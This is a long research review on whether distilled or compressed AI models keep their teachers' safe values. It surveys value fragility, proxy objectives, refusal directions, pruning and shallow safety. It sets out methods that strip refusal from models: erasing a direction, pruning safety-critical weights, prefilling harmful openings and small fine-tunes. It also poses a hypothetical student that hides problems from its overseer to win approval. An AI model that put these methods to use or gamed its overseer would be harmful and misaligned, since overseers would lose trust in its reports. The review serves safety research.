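A short proof shows that an error in values does little harm if it is small everywhere. If the student's estimate of value is off by at most ε for every outcome, then at worst it overrates the outcome it chooses by ε and underrates the best one by ε, so its choice is worse than the best by at most 2ε. A participant in the debate about fragility concluded that the problem is generalization rather than approximation. The student that learned the sum was accurate near its examples and badly wrong elsewhere.

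If a student's training examples come from ordinary use, matching its teacher on them is evidence that the student will spend a nearly even budget well, but much weaker evidence about what it would do with the whole budget.

### Objectives that leave something out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) shows when leaving something a person values out of an AI's objective is ruinous. In the paper's model, a person cares about several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each, but limited resources force trade-offs between them. The person gives a robot a proxy objective that includes only some of these attributes, and the robot keeps increasing that proxy for as long as it can.

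They first prove that if the world settles into a final state, every attribute omitted from the proxy ends at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the proxy, so the state wouldn't be final. The robot lowers the omitted attributes only because this frees resources.

This may or may not be bad for the person. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that it is ruinous under two conditions:

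- If the robot changes the world far enough in any direction, the result is either impossible or undesirable. Formally, for every level of utility *u*, the set of feasible states worth at least *u* is compact, which here means closed and bounded.
- At least one omitted attribute can fall low enough.

Under these conditions, the robot eventually pushes the person's utility below any given level, provided that the omitted attribute can fall far enough for that level. This holds whichever attributes the proxy includes and whatever algorithm the robot uses. The compactness condition is also necessary, because without it a robot could pursue some incomplete proxy to the limit while the person's utility kept returning to an acceptable level.

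Diminishing returns usually satisfy the compactness condition. It's enough that utility and resource use each add up across attributes, that each extra unit of an attribute uses at least some fixed amount of resources, and that the utility gained per unit of resource shrinks toward zero as the attribute grows. The square-root version of the five goods meets these conditions. The forgotten good still falls to its minimum, as in the first proof, but people lose only 11 per cent because that minimum is zero and the good can't fall further.

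The paper's example is a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Utility is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. If the proxy contains only revenue and engagement, utility rises at first, levels off and then drops below where it started, and the same happens with any other pair. If no attribute can go below zero, the loss is serious but bounded. The site ends with a utility of about 14.1, compared with a best possible total of 20, with 5 of each attribute.

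These results apply to a student that has lost a value completely, not to one that has kept every value but misjudged their importance. They also assume a robot that optimizes without limit. *When is unlimited optimization catastrophic* also studies what happens as optimizing power increases. It defines an agent's values as catastrophic, to a given degree, only if every optimizer that pursues them eventually pushes human value below a certain level and keeps it there. The definition covers every optimizer because some mistaken values lead to different outcomes with different optimizers. For example, a student that weighted the five goods equally and maximized their sum would be indifferent between splitting the budget evenly and spending it all on one good, so the outcome would depend on how it broke the tie.

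Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also describe remedies. If the robot can hold the omitted attributes constant, and the proxy ranks the remaining ones as the person does, any increase in the proxy also benefits the person. Alternatively, the person can keep replacing the proxy, each time listing the attributes that would benefit most from more resources. This works as long as the robot wastes nothing and changes the world slowly compared with how often the person updates the proxy. If the robot might be wasteful, the only plan that is safe in the worst case is to switch it off immediately.

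Replacing the proxy also requires a robot that doesn't interfere when the person changes its objective. A student with seriously incomplete values could therefore still do good if it works slowly and accepts correction. A weaker student is more likely to be slow enough, but its developers have to keep watching it and updating its aims after release.

### Whether training forgets the nose

Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, doubts that trained models make errors of this kind. She thinks Yudkowsky's examples show that value is lost if one of its components is removed entirely, and that this implies little about smaller changes. Human faces are fragile in the same sense, because a face without a nose doesn't look normal. But models trained on photographs almost never leave out the nose. A person listing human values from memory might leave out boredom, much as a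 child drawing a face from memory might leave out the nose. Grace expects a model trained on a lot of data to make smaller mistakes.

She also points out that human values cover a region rather than a single point. People would probably disagree somewhat even after long reflection, and one person might reach different conclusions depending on how the reflection went. If an AI's values fell within that region, letting it shape the future would be no worse in expectation than letting another human do so. The argument then depends on how close is close enough, which she says nobody knows. She makes an exception for a model that only pretends to share its developers' values, since its real aims could be almost anything.

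Grace's comparison suits distillation fairly well, because a student can learn from a huge number of its teacher's outputs. The comparison is weaker for values that rarely show in the training examples, since nearly every photograph of a face contains a nose. A student with too little capacity could completely drop a scruple that changes only one answer in a hundred thousand. Values like this are the most likely to be lost, and they may include whatever would restrain the teacher if it had a great deal of power.

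Critics of the comparison to face generators argued that a powerful AI would look for the outcome that scores highest by its own standards. They said the right test was therefore the image a model rates as most like a face, and images built to maximize a network's response tend to be full of noise and odd patterns. Defenders answered that nobody uses face generators this way, and that the most typical face from a generator looks normal. Whether the comparison holds depends on how developers use the student. It fits a student that imitates its teacher's answers. But if developers have the student score thousands of plans and carry out the winner, they are searching for whatever it most overrates.

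Grace wrote that she couldn't describe a slight difference in values that would be catastrophic. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives a possible example. In it, an agent can either keep something useful, such as money, or go on to its real goal. Reaching the goal brings a large reward, but the agent must then wait a long time for another chance. Suppose the reward is 100 and the wait is 100 steps, so pursuing the goal repeatedly earns about 1 per step. If training has mistakenly attached a reward of 5 per step to having the money, the agent earns more by keeping it and never pursues the goal.

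Nothing is missing from this agent's values, and it still values reaching the goal twenty times as much as a step spent holding the money. A student that imitates a teacher who always gathers information before acting might make a similar error and come to value gathering information for its own sake. The example depends on the long wait. If the wait lasted only ten steps, the goal would earn about 10 per step and the same error would do no harm.

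In response to an earlier version of Grace's argument, the alignment researcher John Wentworth objected that nobody knows how to measure whether two sets of values are close. Values that seem similar to people may be far apart in a network's internal representation, and vice versa. Shah replied that machine learning has been good at finding suitable measures of similarity for vision and speech, where simple rules fail. Wentworth's objection is a particular problem for compression because, although an engineer can calculate exactly how much quantization has changed each weight, there is no comparable way to calculate how much it has changed the model's aims.

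### How hard the student optimizes

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, has examined whether values are fragile only under extreme optimization. In the usual example, an AI wants to make as many paperclips as possible, and even a mild effort to do so produces little that people care about. This suggests that extreme optimization isn't needed, but Carlsmith notes that paperclips are very far from human values, so the example is of little use for judging small errors. He suggests considering instead an AI that tries to be helpful, harmless and honest but has a slightly odd idea of what these words mean. When two sets of values are this similar, mild pursuit of either tends to produce similar behaviour, and it takes strong optimization to make the behaviour diverge. He concludes that some degree of extremity is important to the argument, but considers it an open question how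 much.

He also questions whether a powerful AI must optimize so hard. Its aims might be easy to satisfy, like making at least one paperclip, or it might follow rules about how to act as well as pursue outcomes. He thinks some direct concern for what others value could fairly easily remove the fragility. In the five-goods example, if the student that forgot a good spends a tenth of its budget as people would wish, the forgotten good gets 0.1 and the product rises from 0 to 0.23. People still lose more than three quarters of the value.

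Carlsmith is less sure that having many AIs with different values would help. A universe divided between makers of paperclips, staples and drawing pins would be as worthless to people as one full of paperclips. The prospects are better if each AI has most of the right values. Suppose five students each control a fifth of the budget, and each has forgotten a different good. Every good then gets 0.25 from each of the other four students, for a total of 1, which is what it would have got if no one had forgotten anything.

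Compressed models usually lack such variety, because a developer makes one student and runs many copies of it. If five copies have all forgotten the same good, it gets nothing and the product is 0. The copies together can therefore do as much damage as a single powerful optimizer, even though each may be weak and have only a small share of the budget.

### Pointing to the overseer's values

The five-goods student stores its own copy of human values. Christiano's act-based agent needs only a pointer to its overseer's wishes, which is smaller, and finds out what he wants when it has to choose. A student built this way can rely on the overseer for the correct weights. If it spends too little on one good, he objects and it spends more. In the exchange about Grace's earlier argument, Shah said he would rather have an AI that tries to help people than one that guesses their values and optimizes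 for them.

Wentworth was not convinced that this avoids the central problem. He agreed that a vision model with rich enough data would probably learn roughly the human concept of a tree, but he did not expect the same of concepts like wanting something or being an agent, which the pointer relies on. Another participant had tried to imagine an AI that simply fulfilled human requests, but found the definitions of "fulfil", "human" and "request" so complicated and delicate that pinning them down would take him a very long time.

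Compression could also shift the pointer to something close to the overseer's wishes, such as his approval or the literal wording of his instructions. In ordinary work these nearly always match his wishes, so a student that had confused them would pass most tests, as the student that learned the sum did. They differ when the student can win approval by hiding a problem. Suppose the overseer can't easily check how much of the fifth good there is. A student that aims at his approval might spend nothing on it and report that all is well, and he wouldn't know to object.

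A pointer is therefore easier to store than a full set of values, but an error in it can do wider damage. A student that stores five weights and gets one wrong mainly misjudges one good, while a student whose pointer has shifted from the overseer's wishes to his approval may neglect any good the overseer can't check.

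## Why a simple disposition need not be a robust one

A disposition can be easy to damage even if it takes up little space. A student model that keeps only a pointer to its overseer's wishes has little to store, but compression may still damage that pointer.

A disposition is simpler the fewer bits it takes to describe it well enough for someone to reproduce it. Its robustness is the probability that the behaviour survives a specified change to the model's weights or to its activations, the numbers it computes internally as it reads. The change has to be specified because a behaviour that survives one kind of damage may not survive another.

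Description length also depends on the language of the description. "Do what the overseer wants" is only five words long because English already has words for overseers and for wanting. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, a philosophical paper from 2026, likewise argues that whether a neural network counts as simple depends on how its weights encode what it does. For a compressed student, the relevant length is the length in weights, which could be far greater than the length in English.

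Suppose a model has learned to rank outcomes, and one stored bit determines whether it pursues the best or the worst. That bit is the shortest possible description of an aim, given the ranking. If damage flips each stored bit with 10 per cent probability, it will reverse the aim 10 per cent of the time.

Now suppose a model stores a million-bit text 49 times and reads each bit by majority vote among the copies. Under the same damage, the chance that even one bit of the text is misread is less than one in a million. The text takes far longer to describe than the single bit but is much harder to destroy.

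The extra copies take up storage, but they add almost nothing to the description length, because "repeat this 49 times" is a short instruction. File-compression programs save space by removing repetition, which is why one wrong bit in a zip archive can make much of it unreadable. An engineer who shrinks a network may similarly remove the repetition that protected its behaviour.

### Margin and redundancy

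A direction is a line in the space of a model's activations along which one feature varies. Suppose a model refuses a request when its activation along one direction is above 0 and complies when it is below. On a typical harmful request the activation is 1, so the decision has a margin of 1. If damage adds random noise with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the decision flips when the noise is below −1, which happens about 16 per cent of the time.

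Another model has nine such directions, each with a margin of 1, and adds the nine readings. The signals add up to 9, but the noises are independent and partly cancel, so their sum has a standard deviation of only √9 = 3. The total is three standard deviations from the flipping point, and the decision flips about 0.13 per cent of the time.

The second model has more signal as well as more directions. We can separate the two effects by holding the total strength fixed, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared margins. Nine directions with a margin of 1/3 each have the same strength as one direction with a margin of 1. Their signals add up to 3 and the noise in the sum is still 3. The decision therefore flips 16 per cent of the time, as it does with one direction, so spreading the disposition out has given no protection against random noise.

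It does protect against damage to a single direction. The table shows how often the decision flips when noise affects every direction and someone also deletes or reverses the signal in one of them.

| How the model stores the disposition | Noise only | Noise and one signal deleted | Noise and one signal reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One direction, margin 1 | 16% | 50% | 84% |
| Nine directions, margin 1/3 each | 16% | 19% | 22% |
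| Nine directions, margin 1 each | 0.13% | 0.4% | 1% |

The top row is the worrying one if, as some experiments suggest, refusal depends largely on a single direction.

An attacker who knows that the model adds up nine readings can push against all of them at once. If each margin is 1/3, a push of 1/3 in every direction brings the sum to 0. That push has a total length of 1, the same as the push needed to erase a single direction with a margin of 1. Having more directions therefore offers no protection by itself, but a larger total margin does, as does redundancy when the damage reaches only some of the copies.

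### A reversed sign in the training code

An accident during an early experiment with human feedback shows how close a good aim can be to its opposite. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler and colleagues (2019) trained a language model to write text that people rated highly. A second model, the reward model, learned to predict the ratings, and training pushed the language model toward higher predicted ratings. A penalty kept its output close to natural language.

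The researchers introduced a bug while reorganising their code that reversed the sign of the reward. They write that this would usually have produced incoherent text, but the bug also reversed the sign of the penalty, so the model was trained to produce text that would get low ratings but was still natural language. Because raters had been told to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, the model quickly learned to write nothing else, however innocent the opening it was given. The researchers were asleep during the run and noticed the problem only after training had finished. They described the result as "not gibberish but maximally bad output" and suggested that any rater should be able to halt training.

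The model was still competent, but its aim was reversed. Finding the text raters would like least takes much the same knowledge of their tastes as finding the text they would like most.

The reversed sign was in the training code, though, and training then adjusted the model's weights to fit it. The accident shows that the two aims have nearly identical descriptions, but not that they are close together in the weights of a finished model. Random damage would have to change many weights in a coordinated way to turn one aim into the other.

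In a reward model the two may be closer. Its last layer multiplies the model's internal state by a single list of numbers to produce a score. If someone reversed the sign of every number in the list, the model would rank every pair of answers the wrong way round without losing any knowledge. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) investigated how such inversions can arise from training on 1,000 pairs of answers, all medical or all financial, with the harmful answer in each pair labelled as the better one. No language model trained on the same pairs preferred harmful answers nearly as strongly as the reward model did. This may be because a language model's last layer has a separate list of numbers for every token in its vocabulary, so there is no single list to reverse.

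### Flat minima

The geometry of training still gives us a reason to expect simplicity and robustness to go together. Training adjusts a model's weights to reduce its loss, a measure of its error on the training examples, and usually ends near a minimum, where small adjustments no longer help much. At a flat minimum, the loss stays low if the weights move a little in any direction, whereas at a sharp minimum it rises quickly.

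A flat minimum has a short description because nobody has to specify its weights precisely. Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber made this argument in 1997, and *Sharpness-Aware Hybrid Model Learning for Architecture-Agnostic Parameter Estimation* (2026) summarises it. For a weight between 0 and 1, 2 bits are enough if any value in a particular quarter of the range works, but it takes 10 bits if the value has to fall within a particular 1,024th.

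Flat minima also take up more volume. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (Fan, Sandlund and Ko, 2025) points out that a minimum twice as flat along each of *N* weights fills 2^*N* times the volume. It also needs one bit fewer per weight, so each bit saved doubles the volume. Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, accordingly measure a network's complexity by the negative logarithm of the volume. They found that networks occupied smaller regions if they fitted their training examples but did badly on new ones.

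They interpret this through the volume hypothesis, which holds that training tends to find the solutions that occupy the most volume in weight space among those that fit the data. If simple functions occupy more volume, training will favor them even though no one designed it to.

### Why simple functions may take up more room

In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) tested whether simple functions occupy more of the space of possible weights. They studied networks that give a yes-or-no answer to each of 128 possible inputs, so each network computes one of 2^128 (about 3 × 10^38) possible functions. They drew the weights at random a hundred million times and recorded which function each network computed. A function's probability fell roughly exponentially with its complexity, so a function with a description ten bits longer was about a thousand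 times less likely. This bias depends on how engineers set up the network. When the researchers drew the weights from a wider range, the bias weakened and trained networks did worse at learning simple functions.

There are also about a thousand times as many functions with ten more bits of complexity. Mingard and colleagues found that the two effects nearly cancelled in their more strongly biased network, so a random draw was about as likely to produce a complex function as a simple one.

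This weakens the case for expecting training to find a simple aim. Suppose one simple aim fits all of a teacher's outputs, and a thousand aims that are each ten bits more complicated fit them too, because they differ from the simple one only in situations the outputs never covered. Training would be far more likely to find the simple aim than any particular rival, but about equally likely to find the simple aim or one of the rivals. More varied outputs from the teacher would help by ruling out some rivals.

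Also, nobody trains networks by random draws, and earlier experiments disagreed about whether ordinary training does much better. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, suspected that the disagreement was due to the amount of training data. They studied small networks in which every weight is either +1 or −1. Using a method from statistical physics, they estimated how well a typical network that classifies all its training images correctly does on new images. With 30 training images of handwritten digits, the typical network recognised 28.5 per cent of new digits, while a network trained in the ordinary way recognised 55.9 per cent. With 600 images, the figures were 75.0 and 81.7 per cent.

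In their other tests, the advantage of ordinary training also generally shrank with more data, which suggests that volume matters more as the dataset grows. Distillation uses far more than 600 examples, so the volume of each possible aim may influence which one a student acquires. But Pakman and colleagues caution that their networks differ from typical ones, and extending the result from digits to a language model's aims is a big step.

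### Why an easily found disposition may be easy to break

Even if training reliably found simple dispositions, they could still be fragile, because a network can store the same function in a robust way or a fragile way. If part of a network multiplies its input by one weight and then by another, the output equals the input whether the weights are 1 and 1 or 100 and 0.01. Adding 0.01 to the second weight raises the output by 1 per cent in the first case but doubles it in the second.

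Laurent Dinh and colleagues showed in 2017 that rescaling a network's weights can make a flat minimum arbitrarily sharp, by the usual measures, without changing what the network does. *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (2025) argues that a sharp minimum doesn't necessarily indicate memorization, since some well-behaved solutions require more precise weights. A disposition that distinguishes a historian's question about bombs from a terrorist's might therefore be easier to damage than a blanket refusal to discuss bombs.

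A simpler model, taken as a whole, does seem to tolerate rounding of its weights better. In *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) studied Pythia, a family of open language models with copies saved at many stages of training. For each copy, they found the smallest number of values each weight could be limited to without raising the loss by more than 0.5. They also estimated the copy's complexity from how quickly the region of weight settings within a loss limit shrinks as that limit is lowered. Over much of training, the number of values needed rose linearly with estimated complexity, and the linear fit accounted for 98 per cent of the variation.

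This is good evidence about average loss but weak evidence about any single disposition. Suppose a scruple affects one token in 10,000, and rounding raises the loss on those tokens by 5, which makes the right token about 150 times less likely. The average loss rises by 0.0005, a thousandth of the increase that Urdshals and colleagues allowed, so the model would pass their test without the scruple.

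### Random, structured and aimed damage

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, measured how far they could move a model's weights before particular abilities failed. (Their "basin" is a region of weights in which a model performs equally well, and is unrelated to Christiano's basin of attraction.) When they moved the weights of Qwen2.5-7B in a random direction, its scores for safety, mathematics and general knowledge didn't change until a certain distance, beyond which they collapsed. In the Qwen and Llama models, safety withstood about as much random movement as general ability and more than coding, but in a Mistral model it failed much sooner.

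The region of stable performance was also wider in larger Qwen models. The model with half a billion weights had hardly any such region, while the 32-billion version's was nearly twice as wide as the seven-billion version's. A small student may therefore tolerate less random damage than its teacher, even if it has learned the same disposition.

Damage from compression has more structure than random noise. Engineers often choose which weights to round or delete by checking the effect on sample text, which protects only behaviour that is common in the sample. The errors may also be correlated. In the example of nine directions with a margin of 1 each, a correlation of 0.5 between the noises raises the chance of a flip from 0.13 per cent to 9 per cent. If all nine noises are identical, the chance is 16 per cent, the same as with one direction.

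Pruning can remove redundancy without any visible effect. If an engineer deletes five of the nine directions, the remaining four still produce the right decision when there is no noise, so testing the pruned model reveals no problem. But if the engineer then quantizes the model and the rounding adds independent noise, the decision flips 2.3 per cent of the time, compared with 0.13 per cent with all nine directions. Experiments are needed to measure how large and how correlated real rounding errors are.

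A change to a model's weights can do far more damage when it is aimed than when it is random. A random change to seven billion weights is spread over so many directions that typically only about one part in 84,000 of its length lies along any one of them. Chen and colleagues searched for the most harmful direction and found that a short move along it destroyed all the abilities they tested. They also proved that a model which withstands random noise must withstand some aimed damage if its users add a little noise to its weights. For Qwen2.5-7B, this guarantee covers aimed changes with a length of up to about 0.01, whereas the model can tolerate random noise with a length of about 251. Even the gentlest additional training they measured moved the weights by 0.071, well outside the guarantee.

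A change to a model's weights can damage its safety in particular, even if nobody intends it to. In one test, Chen and colleagues moved a model's weights either in the direction favored by training on computer code with hidden security flaws or in the direction favored by training on secure code. The model's safety failed after a much shorter move in the first direction, while its general knowledge held up about equally well in both.

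## Experiments inside the model: how little of it safe behaviour occupies

Researchers can target a behaviour for damage only if they know which parts of the model produce it. Since 2024, several groups have looked for the parts of chat models that make them refuse harmful requests, and the parts they found were small.

One way to find what produces a model's refusals is to compare its activations on harmful and harmless requests. Researchers average the activations over each set and subtract one average from the other, which gives a direction. If the model refuses more when they strengthen its activations along that direction and less when they erase it, the direction helps to cause refusal and doesn't merely accompany it. The other way is to rank weights by their estimated contributions to refusals and to ordinary answers, then look for weights that matter only to refusals.

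### One direction for refusal

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) compared activations in 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion weights. In each model they found one direction that, when added to the activations, could make the model refuse harmless requests. A Gemma model altered this way declined to list the health benefits of yoga because yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful". When the researchers removed the direction, the models refused far fewer harmful requests.

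Removing the direction hardly changed the models' general ability. The 70-billion version of Llama 3 scored 79.8 per cent on MMLU without the direction and 79.9 with it. On school mathematics, it scored 90.8 per cent without it and 91.2 with it. Accuracy did fall on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat popular falsehoods, from 61.8 to 59.5 per cent. Arditi and colleagues saw a similar drop in the other model families and suggest that the test's questions about conspiracies and stereotypes are close to what models refuse to discuss.

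A model of this kind represents each token with thousands of numbers, so a single direction is a very small part of what it could use. This fits the idea that a safe disposition is compact, but the direction may be only the last step in producing a refusal. Removing it could stop the model from refusing even if recognising a harmful request takes much more of the model. Researchers have also found directions for humour, sentiment and the language of a text, so refusal isn't unusual in having one.

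One result suggests that something besides refusal survived the removal of the refusal direction from Llama 2 models. These models come with standard written instructions that include safety guidelines. On a test of 159 harmful requests, the seven-billion-parameter model without its refusal direction complied with 79.9 per cent when it received no such instructions, but with only 22.6 per cent when it did. For the 70-billion-parameter model, the figures were 62.9 and 4.4 per cent. Both models had lost most of their unprompted refusals but still largely followed their developer's instructions, which is arguably closer to aligned intent than refusal is. Qwen models showed no such difference, but their standard instructions say little about safety. Arditi and colleagues doubt that the wording explains the whole contrast, and think the two families may also differ in how they respond to such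 instructions.

### A few per cent of the weights

Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, scored the weights of two Llama 2 chat models by how much they mattered to safety and to general ability. They did the same for ranks, the simple patterns that add up to each weight matrix. A matrix in the seven-billion-parameter model has up to 4,096 ranks. The parts that mattered to safety but not to general ability made up about 3 per cent of the weights, or 2.5 per cent of the ranks. Without them, the models complied with most harmful requests.

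Wei and colleagues describe the loss of general ability as mild. The seven-billion-parameter model's average on six tests started at 58 per cent and stayed above 50 per cent after the safety-critical weights were removed. But three of the tests offer two options per question and three offer four, so guessing would score about 37.5 per cent, and a fall from 58 to 50 would remove roughly two fifths of the model's margin above guessing. The result for ranks is clearer, because in one case the model's accuracy stayed at 58 per cent while it complied with 71 per cent of harmful requests in ordinary use.

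The figure of 3 per cent also leaves out most of what refusal depends on, because it covers only the part of safety that a model can lose separately from its general abilities. To refuse a request to plan a fraud, a model has to understand the request and recognise fraud, and it uses the same abilities in its other work. When Wei and colleagues removed the weights that mattered most to refusal, including those that general ability also depends on, accuracy dropped to about 35 per cent, no better than guessing.

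Random damage removes about the same proportion of a small part of the model as of the rest. Three per cent of seven billion weights is 210 million, and if an engineer deleted a tenth of all the weights at random, almost exactly 189 million of these would remain. Wei and colleagues tried random deletion, and by the time they had removed a tenth of the weights, average accuracy had fallen below 50 per cent and safety had noticeably declined. Deletion guided by the ranking, by contrast, could harm one and largely spare the other.

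Keeping the safety-critical weights unchanged doesn't guarantee that the behaviour survives, either. Wei and colleagues held 48 per cent of the weights fixed, starting with the most important for safety, while they trained the model on 100 ordinary examples. It then complied with 94 per cent of harmful requests, the same share as when they held nothing fixed. They suspect that training creates new routes around the old mechanism.

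### The first few words of a reply

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) examines where in a reply safety training has its effect. Given 330 harmful instructions, the seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model began 96 per cent of its replies with "I cannot" or "I apologize".

They then tested the base model, which was trained to predict text but had no safety training. It gave harmful answers to 68.6 per cent of the instructions. When they started its reply with "I apologize, but I cannot", the figure dropped to 2.1 per cent. For a Gemma base model, it dropped from 85.4 to 1.0 per cent. In the human writing that base models learn to predict, people who begin by declining a request rarely go on to fulfil it. Training can therefore make such a model look safe just by making it begin with a refusal.

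Qi and colleagues found signs that safety training had mainly changed the first few tokens of a reply. They gave the safety-trained model and its base model the same harmful answers and compared how the two predicted each token. The predictions differed greatly over the first few tokens and much less afterwards. When the researchers started the reply with part of a harmful answer, the chance that the safety-trained model would respond harmfully rose from near zero to over half.

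The proposed explanation is that safety training rarely penalises anything after the opening of a reply. People who write example answers don't start explaining how to commit a burglary and then refuse to continue. In reinforcement learning, where the model is scored on its own replies, a model that always opens with a refusal never gets far enough into a harmful answer to be marked down for it.

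This is a problem for the simplicity argument. As the argument predicts, training produced a disposition with a short description, but it was a disposition to open with certain words. That is even simpler than wanting to protect people, and it scores almost as well. A student that learned from such a teacher's refusals might copy the opening and have no more concern for the people involved than the base model had.

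Shallowness seems to depend on the training method, though. Qi and colleagues made the effect reach deeper by training on examples that begin harmfully and then turn back to a refusal. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that training in stages suppressed unsafe text about three times as strongly overall as a standard method, and 2.7 times as strongly between the 20th and 100th tokens. Training may also be able to use a model's internal signs that a reply is harmful. According to *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025), these signs grow clearer as the reply goes on, but researchers can read them easily only if they insert the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn.

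### Several directions

Later work has corrected the claim that a single direction controls refusal. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) searched for directions by their effect on the model's replies instead of by averaging activations. They found cones of up to five dimensions in Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models. Each cone contains every mixture of a few basic directions in positive amounts, and each mixture affects refusal much as the original direction does.

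Two directions at right angles can still interact, because a network's layers mix them. Wollschläger and colleagues showed that erasing one could weaken another in later layers. So they searched for directions that did not affect each other in this way, and also found several, though each additional one had less effect on refusal.

Whether several directions make refusal redundant depends on how they work together. If a model needed only one of five directions to refuse, and damage destroyed each independently with a probability of 5 per cent, refusal would fail about three times in ten million. If it needed all five, refusal would fail 23 per cent of the time. Erasing a single direction weakened refusal, which shouldn't happen if the others could fully replace it. But erasing several independent directions from a small Gemma model weakened refusal more than erasing one, so it doesn't simply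 depend on every direction being intact. The directions are probably partly redundant, which would give refusal less protection than their number suggests.

The smaller Qwen models supported fewer dimensions, perhaps because they represent each token with fewer numbers (1,536 in the model with 1.5 billion weights, 5,120 in the one with 14 billion). A small student may therefore have fewer ways to refuse than its teacher, even if it refuses as often.

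In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) looked beyond harmful requests to cases where models decline because a question is missing information, asks for something they can't do, or assumes they have a body. Across 11 such categories, the directions typically had cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means identical and 0 means at right angles. Yet strengthening any of them had nearly the same effect on how often the model refused, both overall and for harmless requests. The directions differed in how they made the model refuse. It might cite a policy, ask for the missing details or politely deflect.

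Erasing the safety direction left 30 to 50 per cent of refusals in the non-safety categories intact. Joad and colleagues conclude that different kinds of refusal share a core of internal features and add specialised ones. This reconciles the earlier findings, since one direction can control whether a model declines while many shape how it declines. It also weakens the link between refusal and good intent. Some of what researchers measure as safety is a general tendency not to answer, which also appears when a user has forgotten to attach a file.

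### Knowing that a request is harmful

The part of a model that detects harm may be separate from the part that produces refusals. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied three chat models with seven or eight billion weights. They found that activations at the end of a user's request mainly reflected whether the request was harmful, while activations a few tokens later, just before the reply, mainly reflected whether the model would refuse. In Llama 2, the directions for harmfulness and refusal had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1.

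Pushing a model along either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction can make it refuse, so Zhao and colleagues designed a test to separate the two. They gave the model a harmless request and asked whether the request could cause harm, to be answered "Certainly" or "No". Pushing along the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", as if the model now classed the request as harmful. Pushing along the refusal direction generally left the answer at "No". The refusal direction seems to produce the wording of a refusal without changing the model's assessment of the request.

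The same measurements help to explain some mistakes. When a model wrongly refused a harmless request, the classifier usually still labelled the request harmless from the model's activations. When a model complied with a harmful request, the classifier still labelled it harmful 94 per cent of the time in Llama 2, 59 per cent in Llama 3 and 55 per cent in Qwen2. Llama 2's failures to refuse therefore look almost entirely like failures to act on harm it had recognised. In the other two models, a large share may have been failures to recognise the harm, which are failures of competence, although the classifier could also have misread the activations.

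Wei and colleagues had seen a hint of this difference. More than half of the attention heads in their model, the components that move information between tokens, distinguished harmful from harmless instructions with over 95 per cent accuracy. But removing the most accurate heads separated safety from general ability less well than removing the weights they had picked out by ranking. Information about harm seemed to be spread more widely through the model than the mechanism for refusing.

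Zhao and colleagues also trained the models on between 50 and 400 examples of compliance with harmful requests. The models began to comply with new harmful requests, but their internal classification of those requests hardly changed. A critic of Christiano's view would expect this result, in which the models keep the knowledge but lose the willingness to act on it. Recognising harm doesn't imply an intention to prevent it. A poisoner, for example, knows what the poison does. The surviving ability to recognise harm may still make the models easier to repair, because a developer would only have to restore their response to it.

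### The character of the assistant

Refusal is a narrow stand-in for intent, and some researchers have measured character more broadly. Work on persona vectors in 2025 found directions in models' activations that correspond to character traits, and showed that later training can push a model along them in ways its developers don't expect. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) used similar methods to map whole characters. They had three models, with 27 to 70 billion weights, play 275 roles, from consultant and debugger to ghost and trickster, and recorded the average activations for each role.

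Only 4 to 19 dimensions accounted for 70 per cent of the variation among roles. The most important one ran from fantastical characters to evaluators, analysts and consultants, and the order of roles along it was almost the same in all three models. The model's normal manner as an assistant lay close to one end. Lu and colleagues defined the assistant axis as the average activations of the normal assistant minus those of all the other characters.

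This axis is arguably a better measure of an intent to help than the refusal direction. The researchers asked models to play characters who would go along with harmful requests, and these prompts succeeded between 65 and 89 per cent of the time. Pushing the models toward the assistant end of the axis greatly reduced harmful responses. In most cases the model steered its answer toward something harmless rather than refusing. For instance, one model playing an eco-extremist was asked how to disrupt businesses, and it suggested boycotts and reports to regulators instead of sabotage.

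But the axis measures distance from the usual assistant, not harmfulness. Playing an angel and playing a demon took the model about equally far from the usual assistant, yet it was harmful more often as the demon. Across all the roles, a model's position on the axis correlated only moderately (0.39 to 0.52) with how often it answered a harmful question in the next turn.

Base models already contain something like the axis. When Lu and colleagues steered two of them along it and had them complete the sentence "My job is to", the completions more often described the work of therapists, consultants and the like. Safety training seems mostly to select a kind of helpful character that the model already learned in pretraining. This supports the view that safe behaviour is compact, and it matters for distillation because a student that starts as a base model may only have to learn which of its existing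 characters to adopt.

It also suggests that the choice is easy to change. Lu and colleagues found that models stayed close to the assistant end while they helped with code or writing but drifted away, with no change to their weights, in conversations with emotionally distressed users and in discussions of their own nature. In one conversation, a model drifted until it encouraged a user's suicidal thoughts. Preventing activations from falling below their normal range along the axis cut harmful responses to the role-playing prompts by nearly 60 per cent, with no overall loss on four tests of ability. Lu and colleagues describe models as only "loosely tethered" to the assistant, so a student could inherit the whole character and still lose it during a long conversation.

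### Ability under the same test

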